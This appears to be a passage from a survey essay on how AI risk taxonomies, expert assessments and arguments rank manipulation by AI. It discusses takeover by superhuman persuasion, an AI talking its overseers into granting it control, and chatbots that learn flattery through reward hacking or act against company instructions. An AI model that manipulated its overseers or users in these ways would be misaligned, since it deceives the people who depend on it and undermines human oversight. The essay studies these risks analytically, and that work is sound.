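Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix four questions: which AI systems a risk comes from, when its effects arrive, how certain it is, and how extreme it is. Each question has a range of possible answers, and the answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others.

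| Question | A chatbot tricks a pensioner out of savings | Today's chatbots slowly wear down trust in shared facts | A future AI talks its overseers into giving it control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | Current | Current | Much more advanced |
| When are the effects? | Immediate | Over decades | Possibly permanent |
| How certain? | Well understood | Uncertain | Speculative |
| How extreme? | Severe for one person | Possibly society-wide | Possibly everyone |

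The loss of trust is neither purely a near-term harm nor purely a long-term one, because the systems exist now but the effects could last for decades. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that these two labels had led researchers to neglect this combination. Manipulation is both a near-term and a long-term risk because it exploits weaknesses in people, which are much the same whether the manipulator is a simple chatbot or a superintelligence. Some research, such as testing whether a system exploits its users' trust, therefore helps with both risks. Other work helps with only one. A bank's fraud checks, for example, will not stop an AI from persuading its own overseers.

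The labels also hide what people disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real dispute was about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem at that point. Other disputes are moral. Someone who believes we owe most to the worst-off people alive today could accept everything Hendrycks and colleagues say about catastrophe and still choose to work on discrimination.

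### The distraction argument

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* responds with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to pay some attention to extinction, but it does not rule out that doing so distracts from present risks.

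*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then draw effort away from present harms. Both steps are open to doubt. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about existential risk.

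In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of AI's existential risks changes what ordinary people worry about. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that only their content would differ between groups.

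Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how big their impact would be. The table gives the effects of the existential headlines. The p-values, adjusted for the number of hypotheses, show how easily chance alone could produce such a result. Researchers usually want them below 0.05.

| What people rated | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
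|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (p < 0.01) | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The headlines made people take existential risk a little more seriously. The only possible sign that they distracted people from immediate risks was a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of those risks, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. In that experiment, every group also rated immediate risks above existential ones for capability and likelihood.

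The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not stop people caring about bias or job losses, at least immediately afterwards. But critics of extinction talk were mostly worried about its effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A participant can raise both ratings at once, while parliaments and foundations have to divide limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to those resources.

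### The argument from superhuman persuasion

Manipulation gets its highest place in arguments about AI that persuades better than any human. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, gives a recent version with five premises:

1. Current AI systems persuade about as well as people do.
2. AI could become much better at it than the best humans, and has a reasonable chance of doing so soon.
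3. Superhuman persuasion is a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover.
4. It could also be catastrophic without a takeover.
5. People should therefore do much more to prevent and counter it.

Linch uses "persuasion" broadly to cover lies, selective truths, flattery that a system picked up in training, and changing what people expect others to do. The term excludes threats at gunpoint and crude bribes. For superhuman persuasion, Linch has in mind a system that is substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton, not one that can hypnotize people.

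The premise about current systems has the most evidence behind it, including the experiments reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) places mid-2026 systems between professionals and the very best humans in laboratory conversations, but only between ordinary people and professionals in the real world. Linch also warns that how persuasive these systems are is surprisingly hard to measure.

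Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, objects that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use this technology, yet there is no evidence that it works outside studies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects that turning the ability into real influence will be harder. Linch accepts much of this and notes that industries that depend on persuasion have adopted AI no faster than other office work. The objection does little to weaken a premise that claims only human-level ability. It is a bigger problem for the next premise, because if success in studies does not carry over to the world, greater success in studies may not either.

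Nobody has yet seen a system persuade at the level Linch describes, so the claim that one could arrive soon rests on argument. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that is in their interest and show them the evidence. An AI that was extraordinarily good at spotting mutually beneficial deals would therefore be extraordinarily persuasive without lying. This seems right, but making honest deals is very different from taking over. The argument supports Linch's case mainly if some deals benefit both the AI and the person it persuades but harm everyone else.

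In *slightly super persuasion will do*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one writer suggests that machines may take longer to surpass humans at persuasion, because persuading others has helped humans to reproduce for a very long time and evolution has probably optimised our minds for it far more than for mathematics. The writer then wonders whether this is wrong, since language models already argue well. Most of the article predates a set of reports on how fast AI is speeding up AI research, and Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to come before AI fully automates that research.

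The case for takeover by persuasion is that an AI that cannot yet act in the world on its own could get people to act for it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that trusting the AI would nearly always turn out well, and that its persuasion would not feel like a sales pitch. The danger is that people would not notice the few occasions when its advice was wrong. A reader commenting on the post asks for a concrete example of something catastrophic that an AI could convince people of but human advisers would not have. The reader also suspects that developers will restrict what their systems say on the biggest questions, such as whether AI is misaligned.

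The question about human advisers is fair. The closest Linch's article comes to answering it is the example of generals who each come to believe that all the others support a coup, which can lead them all to support it. Human plotters have used that trick too, so the argument works only if AI can do it more often, more reliably or in more places at once. Persuasion also matters less on routes where the AI can already do without people, which may be why Linch limits the premise to many of the earliest and most probable routes.

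The idea that AI could cause a catastrophe without taking over has a longer history. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, which is labelled as speculation, quotes a prediction of software that finds the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience. Such software could do damage without having aims of its own. Linch worries that people could come to believe false things just when they have to make decisions about very powerful AI, or could permanently adopt preferences they would not have reached with better reflection. One objection is that rival persuaders may cancel each other out. Another is that people may learn to ignore clever arguments, though they would then ignore the good ones too. A further difficulty with the worry about preferences is that somebody has to say what people would have concluded with better reflection.

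Doubting that superhuman persuasion will arrive lowers the estimated risk of both takeover and other catastrophes, so it matters more than doubting takeover alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that superhuman persuasion has a 50% chance of arriving. If it does arrive, it has a 10% chance of causing a takeover and an independent 10% chance of causing some other catastrophe. The chance of at least one is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or 9.5%. Rejecting the takeover premise entirely lowers this to 5%, while reducing the chance of arrival to 10% lowers it to 1.9%.

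Besides the other premises, the call for more action requires that countermeasures work and that the effort would not do more good elsewhere. Linch thinks persuasion is among the most important AI capabilities to worry about and that many people in AI safety treat it as one item among many. Yet even Linch now leans towards a pause in AI development as the greater priority.

### Damage that builds up

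Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes that smaller harms from AI could accumulate into a catastrophe without any superhuman ability. They would gradually weaken markets, democratic institutions and trust, until a shock that a healthy society could have absorbed caused a collapse with no recovery. Writers on existential risk usually imagine a decisive event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. Kasirzadeh, who was also one of Weidinger's co-authors, lists manipulation first among the social risks that could contribute, ahead of misinformation, malicious use, data leaks, discrimination, surveillance, and environmental and economic damage.

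For this to happen, AI has to do lasting damage. Much of the damage is real, but AI is often only one cause of it. For example, people distrusted politicians and newspapers long before chatbots existed. The harms must then reinforce each other faster than society repairs them. Critch and Russell describe how trading algorithms from many companies interacted in 2010 and wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, but people were able to reverse the damage.

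Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a society's resilience is 100, that AI harms remove 5 points a year, and that collapse becomes possible below 60. If repairs restore 4 points a year, the society reaches 60 in 40 years, but if they restore 5, it never does. The yearly harm is the same in both cases, so a catalogue that ranks risks by yearly harm would rank them equally.

The account also needs a threshold beyond which a modest shock is enough to cause collapse. Kasirzadeh suggests that history, expert opinion and monitoring could help to locate one, but leaves evaluating thresholds to other work. Until the threshold is located, nobody can say how close a society is to it. Finally, the collapse must be permanent. A critic could accept everything else and reject this, because societies have recovered from wars, famines and plagues. If the final shock were a war or a pandemic, it would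 also be hard to say how much AI was to blame.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) avoids some of these problems by claiming only that harms from existing AI can make other existential risks worse, so the harms do not have to bring down civilisation by themselves. The idea of accumulation has also spread since. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists accumulation among several independent catastrophic risks and argues that these would remain after developers had built a highly capable AI that does what they intend.

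Accumulation is probably a stronger reason than takeover to rank manipulation highly, because it starts from things that already happen. But it is harder to test, and it does little to help rank harms against each other, since almost any present harm could be a small step towards collapse.

### What scenarios can establish about rank

A scenario can show that a risk is possible, which is enough to put it on a list. It can also support ranking risks by their worst case. On that ranking, anyone who accepts that persuasion could lead to a permanent dictatorship must place persuasion above fraud.

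Ranking risks by likelihood or expected loss requires probabilities that scenarios don't supply, and small differences in the probability of each step can greatly change the probability of the whole. A scenario with six steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, has a 53% chance of coming true. If each step is 70% likely, the chance is 12%. Few readers could tell from the scenario which figure is closer to the truth. Adding detail makes the problem worse, because each detail lowers the probability of the whole scenario while making it easier to picture.

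A low probability for one scenario does not show that the danger is small, however, because other paths may lead to the same result. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used trends, war games and expert comments to write *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a detailed narrative, and said that it depicted one of many possible futures. Hendrycks and colleagues say that some of their catastrophes are more likely than others and that some rule each other out. Nobody can therefore add up the scenarios in such a list to get a total, or measure the importance of manipulation by counting how many scenarios involve it.

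Scenarios are more useful for ranking risks when someone can check one of their steps. Weidinger and colleagues made a modest start by labelling risks "observed" or "anticipated", which showed which entries still needed evidence. In Linch's argument, researchers can use experiments to measure how well current systems persuade, and field studies to look for effects on elections or sales. There are no past cases of the step from such effects to takeover, so its ranking still depends largely on whose judgement the compilers trust.

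## Reviews that merge and compare catalogues

Lists of AI risks are hard to compare because their compilers use the same words for different things. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking personal data it learned in training or to a government using AI to watch its citizens. Reviewers therefore copy the entries from many lists and give each one a code from a common scheme, so that they can count how many lists cover a given risk. The counts depend heavily on the scheme, and most schemes have no single code for manipulation.

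### How researchers built the MIT repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is the largest comparison of this kind. In April 2024 its compilers searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers. They looked for works in English that mentioned AI along with a term such as "taxonomy" or "framework" and a term such as "risk" or "harm". The search, reference lists and suggestions from experts produced 17,288 documents in total.

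Two reviewers labelled a small random sample of the search results as relevant or irrelevant from their titles and abstracts, and a machine-learning program used the labels to rank the remaining documents by how likely they were to be relevant. The reviewers worked down the ranking and stopped once they had seen 50 irrelevant documents in a row and met other conditions. They screened 7,945 documents and left 9,343 unread. As a check, they had picked four papers that the search ought to find, and the program had ranked one of them several thousand documents further down. When the reviewers switched to a different model, the missing paper appeared within the first two results. Even so, obscure lists that nobody thought to check for may still be among the unread documents.

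The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By the end of 2025 it had added 31 more, all recommended by other people, for a total of 74. Only 21 of the 74 came from the keyword search, while 13 came from following citations and 40 from recommendations, so more than half of the collection depends on what people in the field happened to suggest.

The team left out lists that cover only one kind of risk, so El-Sayed and colleagues' map of persuasion harms would not qualify. The repository can show where general catalogues place manipulation, but it excludes the catalogues that cover manipulation in most detail.

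Five researchers then copied every category and subcategory word for word, which gave 1,725 entries. A risk that appears in ten lists produces ten entries, so this total is not a count of different risks. The total also depends on how finely each compiler divides risks. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), nine documents added in April 2025 brought in about 600 entries, while nine more added that December brought in about 200.

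The team coded the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. They chose an existing taxonomy, tried to code a sample of entries with it, changed the categories where entries did not fit, and repeated this until the categories were stable. They did this twice, because some lists sort risks by cause and others by the kind of harm.

To classify causes, they began with a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which classified AI systems by whether they became dangerous before or after release, and whether this happened on purpose, by mistake, through the system's environment or by its own doing. The coders found "cause" too vague to apply, so they split it into the "entity" that acted and its intent. To classify harms, they began with the 2022 version of Weidinger and colleagues' list and ended with seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains.

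### What the lists cover

The coders were able to apply the causal taxonomy to 1,480 entries. The results are fairly even, except for timing:

| Question | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Who causes the harm? | AI system 42%, human 38%, both or unclear 20% |
| With what intent? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, unclear 30% |
| When? | After release 62%, before release 13%, both or unclear 25% |

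The most common combination, at 18%, was a human deliberately causing harm with a system already in use. An AI system unintentionally causing harm after release came next, at 14%.

These figures describe how people write about risks. An entry such as "the model discriminates against women" treats the AI system as the cause, although people chose the data and decided to use the model. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address the risks attributed to humans through training requirements and those attributed to AI through technical standards. The figures don't support this suggestion, because 42% of entries need not account for 42% of the harm, and many of the entries attributed to AI could be reworded to blame a person.

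A typical list covers eight of the 24 subdomains, the narrowest only one and the broadest 20. The domains of AI system safety and of socioeconomic and environmental harm each appear in more than three quarters of the lists, but only 7% cover risks from interactions among many AI systems, and 3% cover the welfare of AI systems. Some lists cover few subdomains because their subject is narrow. Of the two lists with a single subdomain, one is about harm to animals and the other is about interacting AI systems.

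### Seven places for manipulation

No domain or subdomain is devoted solely to manipulation. The closest subdomain is "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", but six others also cover ways AI may mislead people or weaken their control over their decisions. The table gives a key phrase from each subdomain's definition, the share of lists with at least one entry in it, and the cause its entries most often describe.

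| Subdomain | Key phrase | Share of lists | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | "undermining shared reality and weakening social cohesion" | 16% | Unclear or mixed |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | "manipulating political processes, public opinion, and behavior" | 51% | Human, intentional |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | "targeted manipulation of beliefs or behavior" | 37% | Human, intentional |
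| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | "Trust can be exploited by malicious actors" | 33% | Human, unintentional |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | "diminish human control and autonomy" | 34% | Unclear or mixed |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | "dangerous capabilities such as manipulation, deception, or situational awareness" | 49% | AI, intentional |
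| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | "persuasion and manipulation" | 26% | AI, intentional |

The numbering follows the published paper, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, on the project's website, lists fraud as 4.2 and cyberattacks as 4.3. Anyone who combines data from the two should match categories by name.

The percentages can't be added together, because one list can appear in several rows. The rows also include entries that aren't about manipulation. Subdomain 4.1 includes surveillance, 4.3 includes students who hand in essays written by AI, and 5.2 includes people who willingly leave decisions to a machine. The 51% for influence at scale is therefore not the share of lists that discuss political manipulation.

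The counts can also be too low. Several stories in Critch and Russell's taxonomy involve manipulation, but Slattery and colleagues record the taxonomy under only four subdomains, none of which is in the table: weapons and cyberattacks, competitive dynamics, governance failure, and lack of capability or robustness. This is probably because the coders worked from each list's categories.

Only one of the 74 documents, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), has entries in all seven rows. It is a long report by Iason Gabriel and colleagues on software that acts for its users. Such assistants also talk to people and remember them, which may explain why the report covers so many forms of manipulation.

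Some of the scattering probably came from the taxonomy that Slattery and colleagues started with, in which Weidinger and colleagues had already divided manipulation between malicious uses and human-computer interaction. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their starting taxonomy acts as a "lens", and they might well have kept a heading for manipulation if they had started from a list that had one.

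A good argument for the split is that the cases need different remedies. The police can pursue a fraudster and a designer can make a companion app less clingy, but neither will help with an AI system that deceives its own developers. But the methods of influence are often the same, and a researcher studying how well AI exploits trust would have to search seven headings and discard most of the entries. The simplest improvement would be to give each entry that involves manipulation a second code for it, in addition to its existing subdomain.

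### One chatbot, several codes

In this invented case, a companion chatbot tells a lonely man that he is the most interesting person it talks to, and he moves from a $10 subscription to a $40 one so that he can talk to it for longer. His experience and his loss are the same in every row below, but the code changes with the explanation. The codes are also invented, using the definitions in the MIT taxonomies.

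| What lies behind the flattery | Entity | Intent | Likely subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A swindler set up the chatbot to take money from lonely people | Human | Intentional | 4.3 Fraud and targeted manipulation |
| A lawful company told the chatbot to praise users before offering an upgrade | Human | Intentional | 4.3, or 5.1 Overreliance |
| The chatbot learned to flatter because users rated flattery highly, and nobody noticed | AI | Unintentional | 5.1, or 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals |
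| The chatbot plans its flattery to raise revenue, against the company's instructions | AI | Intentional | 7.1 |
| The man asks for praise and gradually comes to depend on it | Human | Unintentional | 5.1 |
| The catalogue does not say | Other | Other | 5.1 |

Timing hardly matters here, since he pays after the product's release in every version.

The lawful company is hard to place because 4.3 belongs to the domain "Malicious actors & misuse", and few people would call an ordinary subscription business a malicious actor. But the definition of 4.3 covers anyone who uses AI to gain a personal advantage over others, and it includes targeted manipulation as an example. A coder will probably choose 5.1 if they go by the domain's title, but will choose 4.3 if they go by the definition.

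The chatbot that learned to flatter is even harder to classify. In the MIT taxonomy, a harm is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but it is unclear whose goal counts. The engineers wanted satisfied users and did not expect anyone to overspend, so from their side the harm was unintentional. But if a coder describes the chatbot as pursuing high ratings, flattery is how it gets them, and the harm starts to look intentional. Subdomain 7.1 also includes reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not want. Classifying the flattery as reward hacking would move the case from human-computer interaction to AI safety.

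If the company then discovers what is happening and decides to leave it alone because revenue is up, someone classifying the risk could reasonably change the entity from AI to human and the intent from unintentional to intentional, even though the software has not changed.

Entries rarely give coders full details of a risk. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its authors presented it and tried not to guess at intentions. An entry reading only "companion apps may lead lonely people to overspend" would get "other" for both entity and intent. One reading "language models may be able to talk people out of their money" might go under 7.2, dangerous capabilities, even if its author had the same chatbot in mind.

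### Manipulation as a source of systemic risk

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) reviews academic writing on harms to whole societies or economies. Three reviewers independently screened the titles and abstracts of 1,452 documents, and the team kept 86. From these it drew 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources, meaning things that cause or contribute to the harm.

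The 13 categories are control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. Manipulation is not one of them, but it appears among the sources, as "Ability to persuade" and "Widespread use of persuasion tools", and in the descriptions of other sources, such as "AI in totalitarian regimes".

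This separates hazard from harm more closely than the MIT taxonomy does. If AI-written propaganda destroys trust in elections, the harm is the damage to democracy, and the hazard is the ability to persuade. But a policymaker who reads only the list of risks will not see manipulation at all. Uuk and colleagues write only that widespread use of persuasion tools could lead to systemic harm, without naming which of the 13 risks they mean.

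The arrangement also assumes that manipulation matters because of what it leads to. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms people by interfering with how they decide, even if no institution suffers. If chatbots covertly steered most purchases in a country, it might still have working elections and a healthy economy, and it is unclear which of the 13 categories would cover this manipulation. The closest is probably "Information", which includes large-scale influence on how people come to know things. The case of the man with the $40 subscription would be included only if a great many people were in his position.

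The search by Uuk and colleagues may have missed some relevant work. They tested two sets of search terms and kept the one that found relevant documents about twice as often. That set required a phrase such as "systemic risk", "societal harm" or "existential risk", so a psychology paper on mass persuasion by chatbots would not have turned up unless it used one.

Like the MIT team, Uuk and colleagues recorded what others had written without judging how plausible it was. They ordered both lists alphabetically to avoid suggesting a ranking. They called this a first version, based on a rapid reading of the 86 documents, and said more thorough coding would follow.

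### What companies and governments prohibit

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (Zeng et al., 2024) gives manipulation its own heading. It compares eight government documents from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. The company policies are mostly terms restricting how customers may use a model.

The researchers read every document line by line and recorded each risk it named. They did this by hand because they worried that a language model would make things up. Where two policies described the same risk in different words, they gave it one name, then grouped the results from the bottom up. This produced 314 specific risks in 45 groups, which they sorted into 16 larger groups and then four broad classes. "Manipulation" is one of the 16, next to deception, defamation, political usage and economic harm in the class of societal risks.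 Many of the same researchers then built a set of safety tests, *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), on these categories.

Even so, the heading omits some of what belongs there. The EU's AI Act has a rule against systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Susser and colleagues consider exploiting vulnerabilities central to manipulation, but Zeng and colleagues filed the rule under hate and toxicity, in a group called "Perpetuating Harmful Beliefs". It is hard to see why, and someone who looked up manipulation in AIR 2024 would miss the rule.

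The three governments did not agree on manipulation either. The EU's rules mention manipulative and subliminal techniques, and the Chinese rules mention systems that can mobilise public opinion. The US document was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It covered deception, but Zeng and colleagues do not list manipulation among the categories they found in it. Nor do they name it among the risks that all three governments recognised. (They give the number of shared risks as seven and then name ten.)

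Company policies differed just as much. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek covered the most groups of societal risk, while Google's covered only two or three. Mistral's had no specific prohibitions in this class and relied on a general ban on illegal content. These policies date from 2023 and 2024, and companies revise them often.

Terms of use also cover only one kind of manipulation. They forbid a customer from using a chatbot to deceive voters, but they do not limit how the company's own chatbot treats the customer. A ban in the terms of use would clearly cover the version of the lonely man's story with the swindler, but not the one in which the company told its own product to flatter him.

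AIR 2024 also shows why the number of entries in a category is a poor measure of its importance. Privacy and discrimination account for 132 of the 314 risks, or 42%. Zeng and colleagues reached the 60 entries for discrimination by combining every discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as race, age and pregnancy. Manipulation could easily have had as many entries if they had combined each technique with each type of victim.

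### Other ways of comparing lists

*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) points out that most taxonomies appear in research papers and few come with data that a computer can link. Comparing them therefore takes a lot of manual work, and researchers have looked for ways to automate some of it.

One way to compare categories is to measure how similar their wording is. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a taxonomy of risks from AI agents at work, does this to check that its own categories don't overlap. Software converts each category's name and definition into a list of numbers, then scores each pair of categories from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). The average score was 0.01 for vocabulary. It was higher for meaning, at 0.24, because different words can describe similar ideas.

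Vocabulary is a particularly poor guide to manipulation, because catalogues also call it undue influence, dark patterns, sycophancy and loss of autonomy. Different risks can also share the same words. A program that only counts words would give "Humans manipulate AI systems" and "AI systems manipulate humans" the maximum similarity score of 1, but the first is a security problem in which an attacker tricks a model, and it has little to do with the second.

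Another approach is to leave the lists as they are and record how each category in one relates to categories in the others. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) did this for 18 outside frameworks in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, written on behalf of an auditing firm. They mark whether two categories match exactly, closely, or only in part because one is narrower. For example, leaks of personal data match a single MIT subdomain exactly but an article of the EU AI Act only in part. This is more informative than a tick in a table because it shows where two lists nearly agree. It works best when both lists have a category for the risk, as they usually do for privacy. For manipulation, one heading would have to be linked to as many as seven others.

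### How far to trust the counts

The MIT team acknowledges that it has not tested whether outsiders would assign the same codes to the same entries. A single reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the others where necessary. In a trial, two reviewers agreed on whether to include 21 of 23 documents, but that decision is much easier than choosing among 24 subdomains.

Other researchers have used the MIT taxonomies, and their results give some idea of what such a test might find. *Unmitigated?* (2026) examined large companies' documents. Human coders first decided whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk, before having to say which risk it was. The study measured their agreement on this first decision with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If two coders each say yes to half the passages, they will agree on about 50% by chance, so agreement on 80% gives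 a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of human coders scored between 0.43 and 0.72, which is moderate to good.

The results in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) look better. The researchers hand-coded 300 harms reported in the news into the seven MIT domains, and the language model GPT-4o reproduced their codes with an average score of 0.90 out of 1. This shows that a model can follow one team's coding, but not that two teams would code alike. The score also does not measure agreement on harder choices within a domain, such as between overreliance and loss of autonomy.

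The reviews by the MIT team and by Uuk and colleagues are also limited to sources in English. The MIT collection includes a Chinese framework, but not lists that exist only in Chinese, Arabic or Spanish. Adding such lists could change the findings on manipulation in particular. Zeng and colleagues found that only Chinese rules and companies named "Disrupting Social Order" as a risk, and governments may disagree about what counts as manipulation of public opinion and what counts as political debate.

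The counts could not be used to rank risks even if the coding were perfect. The lists are not independent, because compilers borrow from earlier ones. The 74 documents include three versions of Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, and the first is the most cited document in the collection. When several lists mention manipulation by malicious users, they may be repeating one team's judgement. Low counts are just as hard to interpret. Few lists cover risks from interacting AI systems, but many were written before such systems were widely used.

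The database does not record how likely or severe any risk is, but a later survey asked experts to judge the same 24 subdomains. MIT now also sorts AI incidents and laws by risk, so readers can compare the risks that compilers list with those that people report and governments regulate.

Measuring a risk differs from listing it, as Galdon Clavell and colleagues show with published test results for an early version of GPT-4. The test checked whether the model would reveal email addresses that someone had given it in confidence. It revealed none when simply asked, 51% when the prompt included one example of such a leak, and 84% with three examples. A catalogue would list all three results under the same entry.

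## Scientific assessments written for governments

Governments and international organisations have asked panels of experts to choose the risks that policymakers most need to understand and to assess the evidence for each, because counting how many catalogues mention a risk does little to help a minister decide whether to act on it. The panels have no formula for this, and their decisions about scope and headings can make manipulation look rare or common even when they read the same studies.

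### From thirteen risks to eight

The International AI Safety Report began at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments agreed to support a shared summary of the science on advanced AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts, as did civil society groups and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers and their chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, decided which comments to accept, so no single government could veto a finding. They make no policy recommendations. They depend on companies for much of the data on how people use chatbots.

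The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had separate sections on 13 risks. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do. They reasoned that policymakers most need help where there is the least scientific evidence, and that a United Nations panel would look at AI's wider effects. They dropped the sections on bias, privacy, copyright, environmental damage, market concentration and the global divide in AI research, and added one on human autonomy.

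Whether a model is at the frontier is a natural test for the risk of bioweapons and cyberattacks, where the most capable models are probably the most dangerous, but it fits manipulation less well. A companion app can make a lonely person dependent on it without using a state-of-the-art model. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), developers can also train small open models to persuade as well as frontier ones.

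The eight remaining risks fall into three categories:

- **Malicious use:** criminal uses of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions:** unreliable systems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks:** effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

"Systemic" here refers to risks from widespread use of AI, while EU law uses the word differently. Bengio and colleagues say that the categories can overlap, and that including a risk does not imply it is likely, severe or in need of a policy. The list therefore groups risks by type and does not rank manipulation.

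The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025. It compares AI persuaders mostly with non-experts, because the finding by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues that AI systems out-persuade expert humans came too late to include. The previous edition also became outdated quickly. Writing on it stopped on 5 December 2024, and within weeks OpenAI announced much better test results from a new model. Bengio added a note telling readers that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written.

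### Manipulation and autonomy in separate sections

Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. This is close to the hidden-influence account of Susser and colleagues, and has the same difficulty covering guilt trips and nagging, which the target may be fully aware of. Bengio and colleagues report good evidence that AI can influence people, since in experiments it changes beliefs at least as well as non-expert humans do.

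Bengio and colleagues find much less evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or unusually effective in the real world. When AI companies investigated influence operations that used their models, they saw little sign that people had widely shared the material. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media came from AI. To explain the gap between laboratory and real-world findings, Bengio and colleagues suggest that getting a message in front of people often costs more than producing it, and that in real life people have more to lose from changing their minds and also hear competing views.

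Researchers do not know how AI manipulation works, whether AI can convince people of false claims as easily as true ones, or how robust its influence is under realistic conditions. Realistic tests raise ethical problems because they may involve manipulating people. The known countermeasures are weak. Labelling content as AI-generated has not reduced manipulation, and people who know a lot about AI are deceived by it as often as anyone else.

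The section on autonomy starts from the person affected. Bengio and colleagues say that autonomy requires having your own values and motives and being able to act on them. Both depend on being able to understand and plan. AI can weaken these abilities even when it isn't meant to influence anyone. For example, a few months after clinicians began using AI to help detect tumours, they were about 6% worse at detecting them without it.

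People also trust machines too readily, a tendency called automation bias. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Bengio and colleagues report that a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts this bias. They discuss these shortcuts under autonomy, although most accounts of manipulation treat them as central.

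Some studies link heavy use of companion apps to loneliness and emotional dependence, while others find that chatbots relieve loneliness or have no measurable effect. OpenAI reported signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, which would be roughly a million of 700 million people. This does not show that the chatbot caused the attachment, since people who are already vulnerable tend to use AI more.

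This evidence has large gaps. Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in interactions between people and AI, rarely get access to real conversations, and have followed few users over long periods. Bengio and colleagues also consider it highly speculative that harm to individuals could build up until it damages society as a whole, although one of those colleagues, Kasirzadeh, has argued for a version of this idea.

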